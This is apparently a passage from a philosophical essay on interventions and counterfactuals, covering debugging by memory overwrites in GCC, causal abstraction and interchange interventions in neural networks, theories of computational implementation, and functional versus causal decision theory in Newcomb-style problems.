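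He ran GCC on both versions of the short program and used a debugger to pause the two runs at the same point. His software listed the differences between their memories. It copied some of the failing run's values into the passing run, let that run continue, and recorded whether it crashed in the same place, finished normally or did something else. By repeating this with different sets of values, it searched for the smallest change that still determined whether GCC finished or crashed.

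About halfway through the run, the two memory states contained 42,991 and 43,147 values, with 871 differences. The software first overwrote 436 of the differing values at once, and GCC stopped with an error about its inconsistent state. After 44 tests, one difference remained, an extra node for the operation "plus" in the tree that GCC had built to represent the program. Shortly before the crash there were 1,224 differences, and 15 tests narrowed them down to one pointer, a value that gives the memory location of something else. That pointer made a branch of the tree lead back to itself, so a function following the branches never reached the end.

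Zeller traced the loop to seven lines of GCC by comparing the runs at points in between. These lines applied the rule that (a + b) × c equals a × c + b × c. The rule is correct, but GCC used the same piece of memory for both occurrences of c. The next version of GCC made a separate copy of c.

Zeller could check each step in this explanation by experiment, since the run crashed with the overwrite and finished without it. He applied the method to a few other programs, where it again found single differences. Cleve and Zeller later extended it in *Locating Causes of Program Failures* (2005) to find when new variables become causes of a failure.

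However, overwriting part of a memory state can mislead someone who wants to know why two runs differ. Sumner and Zhang (2013) illustrate this in *Comparative Causality* with a program that reads three numbers, x, y and z. If y is greater than 1 and z is less than 6, the program sets y to 5; otherwise it adds 1 to y. Then it prints y. With x = 1, y = 1 and z = 3, it prints 2. With x = 0, y = 2 and z = 6, it prints 3.

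To find out whether y accounts for the difference, we start the run with 1, 1 and 3, and overwrite y with 2 just before the program tests the condition. Because y is now greater than 1 and z is still 3, the program sets y to 5 and prints 5, which it did not do in either original run. Zeller's method would then include z in the cause, although the condition was false in both runs and z affected nothing else. Sumner and Zhang found this kind of interference in 11 of the 15 real bugs they studied.

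That is a serious problem for a debugging tool, but it is still true that if y had been 2 at that point, the program would have printed 5. Machine A's red light comes on in the same way. In a normal run, R holds 7337 when the inputs are, say, 6289 and 1048, and the check then requires 6289 and passes. After the overwrite, the light turns red because R holds 7337 although the inputs were 6288 and 1048.

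Another of their programs shows why it is safest to trace an overwrite to the end. It reads x and y, and if x is less than 3, it subtracts 3 from y. Then, if x is greater than y, it sets x to 3. Finally, it prints x. Given 5 and 3, it prints 3. If we overwrite x with 1 just before the second condition, it prints 1. If we overwrite x with 1 before the *first* condition instead, the program subtracts 3 from y, leaving 0. At the second condition, x is still 1, which is now greater than y, so the program sets x to 3 and prints 3.

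Zeller also had to make sure that an overwrite made the change he wanted to test in GCC's tree, and didn't only change the contents of a memory cell. A pointer in the failing run held the address of part of that tree. Copying the address into the passing run would have crashed GCC at once, because the same part of the tree probably wasn't there. He had to rebuild that part in the passing run and point to its new address.

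## How to check that an overwrite changes an abstract variable

An engineer can change the number in a calculator's register only by changing the physical states that encode it. Suppose the register has 16 cells, each holding a bit (0 or 1). In binary, 7336 is 0001110010101000 and 7337 is 0001110010101001. Only the last bit differs, so if the engineer sets it to 1, the register will change from 7336 to 7337 and the display will show the new number. But she has not carried out do(R = 7337), and causal abstraction supplies a test that explains why.

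### Two routes from the bits to the number

The test compares two causal models of the same calculator. The *detailed model* has a variable K for the second number typed, one variable for each of the 16 bits, and a variable D for the display. Its equations make the bits spell out 6288 + K in binary and make D the number that the bits spell. The *coarse model* has only K, R and D, with R = 6288 + K and D = R. (We can assume that K is small enough for the sum to fit into 16 bits, which can hold numbers up to 65,535.)

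An *abstraction map*, written τ (tau), turns every state of the detailed model into a state of the coarse one. Here τ reads the 16 bits as a binary number, gives that number to R, and leaves K and D as they are. An *intervention map*, written ω (omega), turns detailed interventions into coarse ones. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe the test as two routes that have to end at the same place. Both start from a detailed intervention i:

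- Carry out i in the detailed model, run the model, and apply τ to the result.
- Use ω to turn i into a coarse intervention, carry that out in the coarse model, and run it.

In symbols, if L is the detailed model, H is the coarse one, and a subscript marks an intervention, the test is

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Suppose someone types 1048 and the engineer fixes all 16 bits to spell 7337. By the first route, the display shows 7337, and τ gives K = 1048, R = 7337 and D = 7337. By the second, do(R = 7337) in the coarse model gives the same three values. The routes also agree if someone types any other number. If the engineer fixes only the last bit, they don't:

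| Second number typed | Display in an ordinary run | Display with all 16 bits fixed to 7337 | Display with the last bit fixed to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1048 | 7336 | 7337 | 7337 |
| 1049 | 7337 | 7337 | 7337 |
| 1050 | 7338 | 7337 | 7339 |

Fixing the last bit adds 1 to an even sum and does nothing to an odd one. It gives the same display as do(R = 7337) in the first two rows but a different display in the third, so it is a different intervention.

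Beckers and Halpern give a general way to find the coarse intervention that matches a detailed one, if one exists. They apply τ to every detailed state in which the chosen values hold, including states that break the model's equations. If the result is exactly the set of coarse states in which certain variables have certain values, then ω(i) sets those variables to those values. Fixing all 16 bits to 7337 yields every coarse state with R = 7337, whatever K and D are, so it matches do(R = 7337). Fixing the last bit to 1 yields every coarse state in which R is odd. No coarse intervention restricts R to the odd numbers without choosing one of them, so ω is undefined for this intervention. In Beckers and Halpern's example of an election with 99 voters, the coarse model has only the total vote of each group of 33. ω is also undefined for making one voter say yes, because that doesn't set her group's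 total to a particular value.

We could also allow more kinds of coarse intervention. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, study operations that modify a variable's equation instead of replacing it with a constant, such as computing a number as usual and then changing one of its digits. The single-bit overwrite similarly changes the equation for R to "6288 + K, plus 1 if that is even", so R still depends on K. The phrase "if the register had held 7337" doesn't describe this change, though an engineer may well want to know its effects.

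ω should follow from τ, because otherwise a modeller could pair interventions however she likes. For example, the display might copy the register in one model, while the two get their values independently in another. In the first model, the only allowed intervention is to set the register. In the second, it is to set the register and the display to the same number. If the modeller may pair "set the register to 5" with "set both to 5", the two models agree under every allowed intervention, although the display depends on the register only in the first. Beckers and Halpern use a similar pair of models to make this argument.

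They count the coarse model as an abstraction of the detailed one if it meets three conditions:

- τ is *surjective*, which means that every coarse state is the image of at least one detailed state.
- Every set of outside circumstances in the detailed model corresponds to one in the coarse model, with none left over, and the two routes agree in all of them.
- The allowed coarse interventions are exactly the images under ω of the allowed detailed ones.

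The result of the test can depend on which detailed interventions the modeller allows. Beckers and Halpern describe an object with a velocity, a height and a mass, and a coarse model that contains only its kinetic and potential energy. If we fix only the mass, any combination of the two energies is still possible, so ω maps this intervention to no intervention on the coarse model. But doubling the mass of a moving object above the ground doubles both energies. The coarse model therefore fails the test unless we exclude interventions on mass alone, for instance by allowing only those that set all three quantities together.

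The calculator's coarse model meets all three conditions if we allow interventions that set K, all 16 bits, the display, or any combination of these. We can then call a counterfactual *licensed* if some allowed physical intervention makes its antecedent true. The model then determines whether the consequent holds. For example, "If the register had held 7337, the display would have shown 7337" is licensed.

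### A network that compares two pairs

A calculator's designers decide which patterns of bits stand for which numbers. Nobody makes that decision for most neural networks, so researchers have to propose a map and test it. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this in a 2025 paper with a network small enough to check by hand. It receives two pairs of objects, each object coded as 0 or 1, and has to classify the pairs as alike if both contain matching objects or both contain different ones.

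The coarse model is a circuit with inputs A₁ to A₄ and three gates. Each gate gives 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise, which engineers call XNOR:

- B₁ = XNOR(A₁, A₂)
- B₂ = XNOR(A₃, A₄)
- C = XNOR(B₁, B₂)

The detailed model is the network, which has four inputs, X₁ to X₄, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output, Y. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with 0. The first hidden layer therefore computes

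- H₁ = max(0, X₁ − X₂) and H₂ = max(0, X₂ − X₁)
- H₃ = max(0, X₃ − X₄) and H₄ = max(0, X₄ − X₃).

Let p = H₁ + H₂ and q = H₃ + H₄, so that p is the size of the difference within the first pair and q is the size of the difference within the second. The second hidden layer computes max(0, p − q), max(0, q − p), p and q, and the output is

Y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q).

The text of the 2025 paper gives the weights in the last two terms as 0.99, without the minus signs. If both pairs contain different objects, p and q are both 1, and these weights would make Y 1.98 when it should be 0. Geiger and colleagues almost certainly intended −0.99, because the formula in *Causal Abstraction* for the larger network on which this one is based subtracts the corresponding terms.

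To compare the two models, τ copies the inputs, sets B₁ to 1 if H₁ and H₂ are equal, sets B₂ to 1 if H₃ and H₄ are equal, and sets C to 1 if Y is 0. It ignores the second hidden layer. In ordinary runs the network then agrees with the circuit:

| First pair | Second pair | p | q | Y | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| same | different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| different | same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
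| different | different | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

It doesn't agree under every overwrite. Suppose a researcher sets the first hidden layer to (1000, 0, 1, 0). The two numbers in each half are unequal, so τ gives B₁ = 0 and B₂ = 0, and the circuit then gives C = 1. But in the network p is 1000 and q is 1, so the output is

Y = 999 − 0.99 × 1001 = 8.01,

which τ turns into C = 0. When both pairs differ, the match breaks down as soon as one difference is more than 199 times the other.

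Small numbers can also cause a mismatch. Suppose the researcher sets the layer to (1, 1, 0, 0). Under τ, both halves count as having equal numbers, so the circuit gives C = 1. But the network's output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means C = 0. No input could have produced this state, because X₁ − X₂ and X₂ − X₁ can't both be positive.

We can solve this by leaving τ undefined for hidden values that no input produces. Beckers and Halpern require τ to cover every detailed state, but Geiger and colleagues allow gaps. With inputs of 0 and 1, each half of the first hidden layer can only be (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1), so the layer has nine allowed states, and the network passes the test in all nine. We can therefore say, "If the network had found the first pair different, it would have given the opposite answer," as long as "different" means that the pair's half of the layer is (1, 0) or (0, 1). We can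 also say what the network would do with a 1000 in its first hidden layer, but we can't describe that state in terms of pairs being the same or different.

### Borrowing a value from another run

A simple way to stay within the allowed values is to take them from another run. In an *interchange intervention*, the researcher runs the network on one input, called the source, and records some of its hidden values. She then runs it on a second input, called the base, and overwrites the corresponding hidden values with the recorded ones. In the example below, she borrows only H₁ and H₂:

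| | Base run | Source run | Base run with borrowed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| First hidden layer | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both pairs are "same" in the base run and "different" in the source run, so in both runs the network's answer is that the pairs are alike. After the overwrite, the network treats the first pair as different and the second as the same, and its answer changes. The circuit's answer also changes under do(B₁ = 0), so the network and the circuit agree. This agreement is better evidence for the map than the ordinary runs are, because neither ordinary run produced the changed answer.

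The calculator's overwrite can be an interchange intervention too. The engineer could type 1049, copy the 16 bits the machine stores, and write them into the register during a run on 1048. Zeller did much the same when he copied values from GCC's failing run into its passing one. So the register can hold 7337 in an ordinary run, though not in one on these inputs.

In the larger network in *Causal Abstraction*, each object can have one of three shapes, which gives 81 possible inputs. These inputs give 6,561 ways to combine a base with one source and 531,441 ways to combine a base with two. Geiger and colleagues wrote code to verify that the network matches its algorithm in every case. Larger systems have too many combinations to test them all, so researchers test a sample and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the proportion of cases in which the network and the coarse model give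 the same output.

### A variable for the sum itself

To try the same test on the supposition that 6288 + 1048 had a different value, someone could add a variable called Sum to the coarse model. Sum would stand for the value of 6288 + 1048 and range over numbers that include 7336 and 7337. The test applies only if τ assigns a value to Sum for each physical state of the calculator.

If the register holds 7336, Sum is 7336. If the engineer overwrites the register with 7337, Sum is still 7336, because the overwrite doesn't change arithmetic. Sum is also 7336 if the battery is flat or the calculator is broken. Because τ maps every physical state to Sum = 7336, it isn't surjective, and no detailed intervention maps to do(Sum = 7337). So none of the engineer's overwrites justifies a counterfactual that starts "if 6288 + 1048 had been 7337".

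One way to try to repair the model is to shrink the range of Sum to just 7336. This makes τ surjective again, but it also removes 7337 from the range, so nobody can set Sum to 7337.

Another option is to define τ so that Sum always equals the register's value, including when that value is 7337. The model then passes the test, but only because Sum has become a second name for R. Beckers and Halpern's conditions are purely formal, so they don't prevent a modeller from labelling a register "the sum". The argument against do(Sum = 7337) therefore also needs the premise that the variable stands for what its label says. A modeller can't both keep that premise and make τ surjective.

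Letting the inputs vary, the repair that looks most natural, does not work because K and Sum can't vary independently. If Sum stands for 6288 + K, typing 1049 sets K to 1049 and Sum to 7337 together. No intervention sets Sum to 7337 while K stays at 1048, as a different sum for the *same* inputs would require. Beckers and Halpern discuss this kind of dependence with a grid of 100 × 100 pixels, each black or white. Their coarse model counts the black pixels in the upper half and those in the left half. The two halves share a quarter of the grid, so the counts can never differ by more than 2,500. An intervention on the pixels can set both counts together, but none can set one count and leave the other completely open. Beckers and Halpern conclude that when coarse variables are not logically independent, some coarse interventions have no meaning.

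Finally, she could drop the requirement that τ be surjective. Beckers and Halpern show the problem this causes, using an example that closely resembles the sum. They take an arbitrary model and add a variable X* that influences everything else. When X* is 1, all the original equations hold, and when X* is 0, the equations can be anything. If τ always gives X* the value 1, the enlarged model agrees with the original under every allowed intervention, whatever equations it has for X* = 0.

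Sum = 7336 corresponds to X* = 1. One modeller might write that if Sum were 7337, the register would hold 7337, another that the register would hold 0, and a third that the display would go blank. All three models pass every test that anyone could perform on the calculator, because Sum is always 7336. Most people would prefer the first model, perhaps with good reason, but that reason can't come from overwriting registers.

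The argument assumes that the detailed model describes only the physical calculator. A modeller could add a variable for the sum to the detailed model, but she would then be assuming the dependence she wanted to test. The argument also does not show that supposing a different sum is meaningless. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that FDT's suppositions are counterpossible, and they could agree that no overwrite carries out such a supposition.

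They might also point out that causal abstraction relates mathematical objects to each other, and argue that an intervention on a mathematical fact should therefore be allowed too. Geiger and colleagues agree that the relation is between mathematical objects: to claim that a brain implements a computation, someone must first describe the brain with a causal model, which the theory then compares with another model. But the two kinds of intervention differ in what the variables stand for. A causal model of a calculator is abstract, but its variables stand for registers and displays that someone could set.

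Geiger and colleagues exclude recursive functions because, as they explain in a footnote, these are a mathematical means of "extensionally capturing the computable functions". An extensional description of a function gives the output for each input but not how the output is computed, so it has no intermediate steps to hold at a chosen value. The footnote fits the argument about Sum but supports it only weakly, since Geiger and colleagues state their view in one sentence and were not discussing logical decision theories.

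### When the map can be anything

Being able to relabel a register as "the sum" gives a modeller a great deal of freedom, which causes problems for claims about single machines. In the register and the XNOR network, each coarse variable has a separate group of detailed variables. Beckers and Halpern call this *constructive* abstraction and expect it to be the most useful kind in practice. This requirement is too strict for most trained neural networks, which spread a piece of information over many units and use the same units for other information.

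*Causal Abstraction* gives a small example in which two units together store two bits along axes tilted by 20 degrees. When both bits are 1, the units hold about 1.28 and 0.60. To change the first bit to 0 and keep the second at 1, a researcher has to change both units, to about 0.34 and 0.94. Neither unit alone stores a bit, but rotating the coordinates back by 20 degrees gives each bit its own axis. A re-description like this, which loses no information, is called a *translation*. In a network trained to compare pairs of objects, researchers found no group of units that matched the variables of the XNOR circuit, but they found both variables after a rotation.

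Once a map may mix variables, however, it can also produce descriptions that look absurd. Take the calculator, ignore the limits on the size of its numbers, and define a new variable R′ as the number in the register minus twice K. With 1048 typed, R′ is 7336 − 2096 = 5240, which is 6288 − 1048. The calculator now fits a coarse model in which it first *subtracts* the second number and then adds twice that number to get the display:

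- R′ = 6288 − K
- D = R′ + 2K

The two routes also agree under interventions. To carry out do(R′ = 5000) with 1048 typed, the engineer writes 5000 + 2096 = 7096 into the register, and the display shows 7096, as the coarse model predicts. So although the machine never subtracts, a test with maps this unrestricted lets us claim that "if the result of the subtraction had been 5000, the display would have shown 7096".

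Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the problem is extremely general. They consider interventions that borrow values from other runs, and translations that may re-describe each layer of a network in any way that loses no information. Their theorem says that *every* algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of *every* network that performs the task, given four further assumptions:

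- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same values in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some set of values that leads to it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

Roughly speaking, each layer still contains enough information to identify the input and can be set to produce any desired output. Someone who knows everything about the network can therefore construct a translation under which each intervention produces the output the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

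Sutter and colleagues also trained such translations. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm had one intermediate variable, for whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. They compared the algorithm with Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible non-linear translation, the interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% for models with random weights, before any training. The two smallest models never learn the task, and the 410-million-parameter model starts to learn it only at about step 3,000 of its training.

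The theorem assumes that the network performs the task, so it doesn't explain these results. More likely, the translation itself learned to do the task. Rotations and similar linear maps gave more believable results. For the 410-million-parameter model, they came close to a perfect match only at the end of training, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model's own performance improved. Sutter and colleagues say this makes them lean towards linear maps, but they can't formally justify the preference.

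Flexible translations sometimes failed. In an experiment on comparing pairs, accuracy stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing, for an algorithm that copied the first object before working out the answer. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their translation was too small to find the match. More importantly, accuracy was low when they fitted a translation to sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names.

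Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. In their view, a network implements an algorithm whenever some translation makes them match, because someone who knows the translation can control the network exactly as the algorithm describes. But they deny that every such match is a good *explanation*. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by judging each pair and then comparing the judgements, we should expect her to cope when arrows replace the faces, as long as she can tell up from down. A translation that fits only the cases already tried gives us no basis for such a prediction.

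A language model with random weights has learned nothing about sentences. Even so, the right translation between its internal values and an abstract variable could make the claim "if it had taken the sentence for ABAB, it would have answered Kristi" pass every test. Controlling the output with a specially built translation is therefore poor evidence that the model has any state that deserves the description "took the sentence for ABAB". This problem doesn't affect claims about the overwritten values themselves. If a researcher puts particular numbers into a layer and the model answers "Kristi", then it would have answered "Kristi" had the layer held those numbers, regardless of how anyone interprets them.

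Whether a coarse claim is justified therefore depends on limits on τ that the formal test doesn't supply. A researcher can state in advance which kinds of map she will consider, then test the map she finds on inputs she didn't use to find it. The map for the calculator's register does well by this standard. It consists of the 16 place values of binary notation, which anyone can write down before the first experiment. These place values work just as well for numbers that nobody has typed yet, and the circuit that drives the display also relies on them.

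## Whether the overwritten machine still computes the function

After the engineer's overwrite, the calculator shows 7337 for 6288 + 1048. We could say that it computes addition but has malfunctioned, or that it has correctly computed a different function. That function, which we can call near-addition, pairs (6288, 1048) with 7337 and every other pair of numbers with their ordinary sum.

It is tempting to think that on one of these descriptions the function must have got a new value. But neither function has changed:

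| Description | Function the machine computes | Its value at (6288, 1048), before and after | Is 7337 correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | addition | 7336 | no |
| Different function | near-addition | 7337 | yes |

The overwrite changed the display and may also have changed which function best describes the machine. After a single overwrite, the calculator will show 7336 the next time somebody types the same sum, so near-addition fits only one run. Choosing a description is harder when the fault lasts. If the last cell of the register is stuck at 1, the calculator adds 1 to every even sum. Its owner would call it broken, but it would suit someone who wanted sums rounded up to odd numbers.

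### What counts as a malfunction

The philosopher Saul Kripke raised this problem, first for people and then for machines, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagines someone who has only added numbers smaller than 57 and now works out 68 + 57, answering 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*, a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Her past answers fit both functions, so they don't show that she should now say 125 rather than 5.

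Kripke argues that how a person would answer sums she hasn't met yet doesn't settle which function she is computing. Some numbers are too long for anyone to take in, so facts about what she would say cover only finitely many sums. People are also disposed to make mistakes, and a list of everything someone would say doesn't show which answers are mistakes. Machines have the same two limitations. A 16-cell register can't hold a number above 65,535, and infinitely many functions agree with addition up to that point. Wires also melt and gears slip. Kripke argues that whether a melted wire is a malfunction depends on what the designer intended, because another designer might have wanted the wire to melt.

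On David Chalmers's account in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), whether a machine implements a program depends on the machine's causal structure. The machine's physical states must correspond part by part to the program's states, and it must be true that the machine *would* make every transition the program prescribes, which was not true of the rock in the sun. One machine can still implement several programs. A calculator with a stuck cell would make the wrong transition for every even sum, so by Chalmers's conditions it correctly implements a program that rounds even sums up, rather than the adding program. The calculator that the engineer overwrote once still implements the adding program, since it would make all the right transitions if she left it alone.

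We can side with the owner of the stuck calculator only if there is a standard that the machine can fail to meet. In *Physical Computation* (2015), Gualtiero Piccinini bases such a standard on a mechanism's purpose, which is also called its function, as when we say that the function of the heart is to pump blood. A calculator's purpose is to add because of what it does for the people who make and use it. A machine *miscomputes* if its purpose is to compute f, it receives the input i, and it returns either something other than f(i) or nothing. The stuck calculator's purpose is still to add, so its output of 7337 is an error.

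This definition uses f(i) as the standard of correctness. We can call 7337 an error only because addition still gives 7336, so calling the overwrite a malfunction presupposes that the function's value has not changed.

The choice of description can matter a great deal to a decision maker. Suppose an agent whose decision function returns "one box" grabs both boxes because her arm jerks. The predictor expected her to take one box, so she leaves with $1,001,000. If she had grabbed both because she was running a different decision program, the predictor would probably have foreseen it and she would have left with $1,000. Her hands make the same movement in both cases, and a person has no designer whose specification we could check to tell them apart.

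### Two calculators with opposite signs

The philosopher William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), doubts that there is any deep fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. For 6288 + 1048, the foreign calculator shows −7336. If the minus sign means there what it means here, the foreign calculator computes the sum and returns its negative, which is a different algorithm. If people there write a minus sign in front of positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation.

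MacAskill concludes that there are just two physical processes, and that whether they match depends on how we interpret their symbols. The same would then be true of an agent and a predictor who simulates her. Under FDT, she should take one box if we interpret the predictor as having run her algorithm, and both if we interpret the predictor as having run something else.

Some defenders of FDT reply that the foreign calculator must find the sum before attaching a sign, whatever the sign means. Both calculators depend on addition, so if 6288 + 1048 were 7337, ours would show 7337 and the foreign one would show −7337.

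That is a good reply to this example. An engineer can check the claim about the foreign calculator's insides by writing 7337 into the register that feeds the sign circuit and seeing whether the display changes to −7337. A difference in notation also doesn't matter in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor's simulation prints "2" when it takes one box and "1" when it takes both, and the predictor knows this when she fills box B, she puts the money there in the same cases as she would if the labels were reversed. When the simulation is an exact physical copy of the agent, the two algorithms could differ only if we interpreted identical parts differently.

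MacAskill's further worry is harder to answer. Most accounts of implementation rely on a mapping from physical states to computational ones, and there are many such mappings, so many processes run many algorithms at once. If some process in the US economy happens to match the steps of the agent's decision function, then to suppose that the function has a different output, she must also suppose a different economy. That could change the value of her options for reasons unrelated to the boxes. Saying that the dependence is on a shared sub-function doesn't help, because the economy would share that sub-function too.

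Chalmers's conditions would exclude many accidental matches, but probably not all. Sutter and colleagues' theorem about flexible maps suggests that an FDT agent, like a researcher interpreting a neural network, needs limits on which mappings count. Given such limits, MacAskill's conclusion that there is "no deep fact" is too strong for exact copies, though it may well be right for looser resemblances.

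### The charge of impossible interventions

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT agents also rely on impossible suppositions. They imagine a CDT agent walking away from a *perfect* predictor with $1,000, and ask him what would have happened if he had taken only box B. He imagines choosing differently but keeps the box empty, so he answers that he would have got nothing. But everyone who takes only box B from this predictor gets $1 million, so his answer supposes that a perfect predictor would have made a mistake if he had chosen differently.

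They show the same oddity with a blackmail letter. The writer never errs, and she sends the letter only if either the agent's house is free of termites and he will pay her $1,000 on reading it, or the house has termites and he won't pay. A CDT agent gets the letter and refuses, as an FDT agent would, and the house turns out to have termites. But if asked what would have happened if he had paid, the CDT agent says that he would still have received the letter and still had termites. In that case, the letter would have been false.

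In the section of their paper titled "Impossible Interventions", Yudkowsky and Soares object that a CDT agent treats his act as unconnected with other processes that run the same decision procedure. Setting his act also disconnects it from his own decision function, which may return "both boxes" while he imagines taking only one.

However, two implementations of the same function can give different results, as machines A and B did for the same sum after the engineer's overwrite. Similarly, a cosmic ray could strike the agent's nerves after the predictor has left. His decision function returns "both boxes", but his hand takes only box B, and he gets nothing. The predictor correctly worked out the agent's decision function but mispredicted his act. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares treat implementations of one function as having identical results "even counterfactually",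 but that can only be true of implementations that don't malfunction.

The CDT agent's supposition therefore conflicts with the stipulation that the predictor is perfect, which is a contingent fact about her, while an FDT agent's supposition conflicts with mathematics. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that both kinds of agent imagine impossibilities, and say the only difference is that FDT agents end up richer. They may be right that FDT agents end up richer, but they do not address the difference between contradicting a contingent fact and contradicting mathematics.

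The comparison with a malfunction has limits, as one of their own examples shows. An agent must take either $1 or $100. There is a minute chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and if it does, she will need a $1,000 check-up. An EDT agent who is almost certain that she will take the $1 regards taking the $100 as a sign that a ray has hit her, which would leave her with a net loss of $900, so she takes the $1. A CDT agent takes the $100. When he sets his act to "take $100", he cuts it off from its causes and doesn't suppose that a cosmic ray caused it instead. If he were imagining a malfunction, he would have to include the cost of the check-up.

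A malfunction proves that an agent's act can differ from the output of his decision function, but not that he should suppose they differ when he deliberates. Most people act as they decide, and a predictor's rare failures to foresee a cosmic ray seem a poor guide to whether to take one box. A defender of CDT needs the separate principle that we should hold fixed whatever our acts don't cause.

The appeal to cosmic rays also fails if the predictor can foresee them. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the Damascus story, the world is deterministic and Death predicts people's actions from a detailed observation of the world's past state, so he would foresee any stray particle. The agent could act differently only if the past were different or a law of nature failed.

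### Choosing in a deterministic world

Causal decision theorists have faced this difficulty too. Schwarz, in *Decision-making under determinism*, introduces it with a choice between raising and lowering your arm. You can't causally affect the past or the laws of nature, so it seems you should hold both fixed when you compare the options. But if the laws are deterministic, the past and the laws together determine what your arm will do.

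Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, sets out the problem as a clash between three attractive claims. If you had chosen differently:

- no law of nature would have been broken;
- the universe would have started in the same state;
- something would have been different.

If we may combine the first two claims and infer what they entail, nothing would have been different. The philosopher David Lewis rejected the claim about the laws. He held that if you had chosen differently, a small miracle (a local breach of the actual laws) would have occurred shortly before your choice. Others, such as Cian Dorr, say that the initial state would have been slightly different. Hedden, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, accepts that either the laws or the initial state depends counterfactually on your act, even though your act can't cause either to differ.

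Both options make trouble for versions of CDT that use counterfactuals. In a case that Gallow adapts from Arif Ahmed, you are certain that the laws are deterministic and that nothing ever breaks them. You have to take one of two bets:

| | No law is ever broken | A law is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Law bet | $10 | $0 |
| Miracle bet | $1 | $11 |

You should obviously take the law bet. But suppose you follow CDT and agree with Lewis about miracles. If you are going to take the law bet, you reason that taking the miracle bet would have required a miracle and so would have paid $11. If you are going to take the miracle bet, you reason that the law bet would have paid nothing, for the same reason. So the miracle bet looks better either way, even though you are certain it will pay only $1. If you agree with Dorr instead, a bet on the initial state of the universe raises the same problem.

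Gallow accepts all three claims but denies that we may combine the first two, which he evaluates in separate causal models. The first model has variables for your choice, whether a law is broken, and your winnings. The second replaces the law variable with one for the initial state. Your choice doesn't influence the laws in the first model or the initial state in the second, so each stays the same when we change your choice, and the law bet is the better one.

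No correct model can contain variables for your choice, the laws *and* the initial state, because unbroken laws and the actual initial state leave only one possible value for your choice. The calculator's model couldn't have separate variables for the second number typed and the sum for the same kind of reason. Gallow's theory therefore doesn't determine whether you should take a bet that the initial state was as it was *and* that no law is ever broken. He says he isn't sure what you should do if offered that bet.

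In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) keep Lewis's counterfactuals but let an agent ignore some of them. In their example, Simone can bet on H, a proposition about the past that she is 99% confident is true. If she bets and H is true, she wins a car worth $10,000. If she bets and H is false, she loses $10. But she also knows that H, together with the laws of nature, determines that she won't bet. Under ordinary CDT, the bet is worth 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90, so she should accept. Yet she could win the car only by breaking a law of nature. Sandgren and Williamson have her drop that outcome and recalculate. Accepting is then worth −$10 and refusing is worth nothing, so she refuses. On their view, "if I were to bet, I would win a car" may be true, but it gives her no reason to bet.

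Other causal theorists, including James Joyce, reply that such cases aren't real decisions, so CDT can't go wrong in them. Sandgren and Williamson answer with a case in which the laws rule out only one of three options, and the agent doesn't know which. The first option pays $100 if the laws rule it out and nothing otherwise. The other two pay $10 if the laws allow them. Plainly, the agent has a real choice and the first option is a bad one.

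In an ordinary Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't know that any outcome would break a law, so she drops no outcomes and takes both boxes, as under ordinary CDT. Sandgren and Williamson hope to keep this result for every version of the problem, but Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that they can. One reason for doubt is a version in which the agent knows that box B is full only if the past and the laws determine that she will take it alone, and empty only if they determine that she will take both. If she drops the outcomes that would break a law, she seems to be left with $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for two. She would then take only box B, without supposing anything false about mathematics.

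### Broken laws and false sums

Supposing that a law of nature fails is usually not equivalent to supposing that a sum has a different value. Relative to the calculator's own rules, an overwrite is a small miracle, because one rule fails once and the altered run contains no contradiction. Lewis's miracles work in much the same way, since the actual laws apply again after the miracle.

The effects of a false sum can't be confined like this. If 6288 + 1048 is 7337 as well as 7336, we can subtract 7336 from both and get 1 = 0. Suppose instead that the sum is 7337 and not 7336. Then 6287 + 1048 is still 7335, but adding 1 to the first number now raises the total by 2, which breaks one of the most basic rules of addition. MacAskill points out that the laws of nature also rely on mathematics. When he tries to imagine the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336, he arrives at one without atoms,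 electrons or anything of value, so imagining it doesn't help someone choose between boxes.

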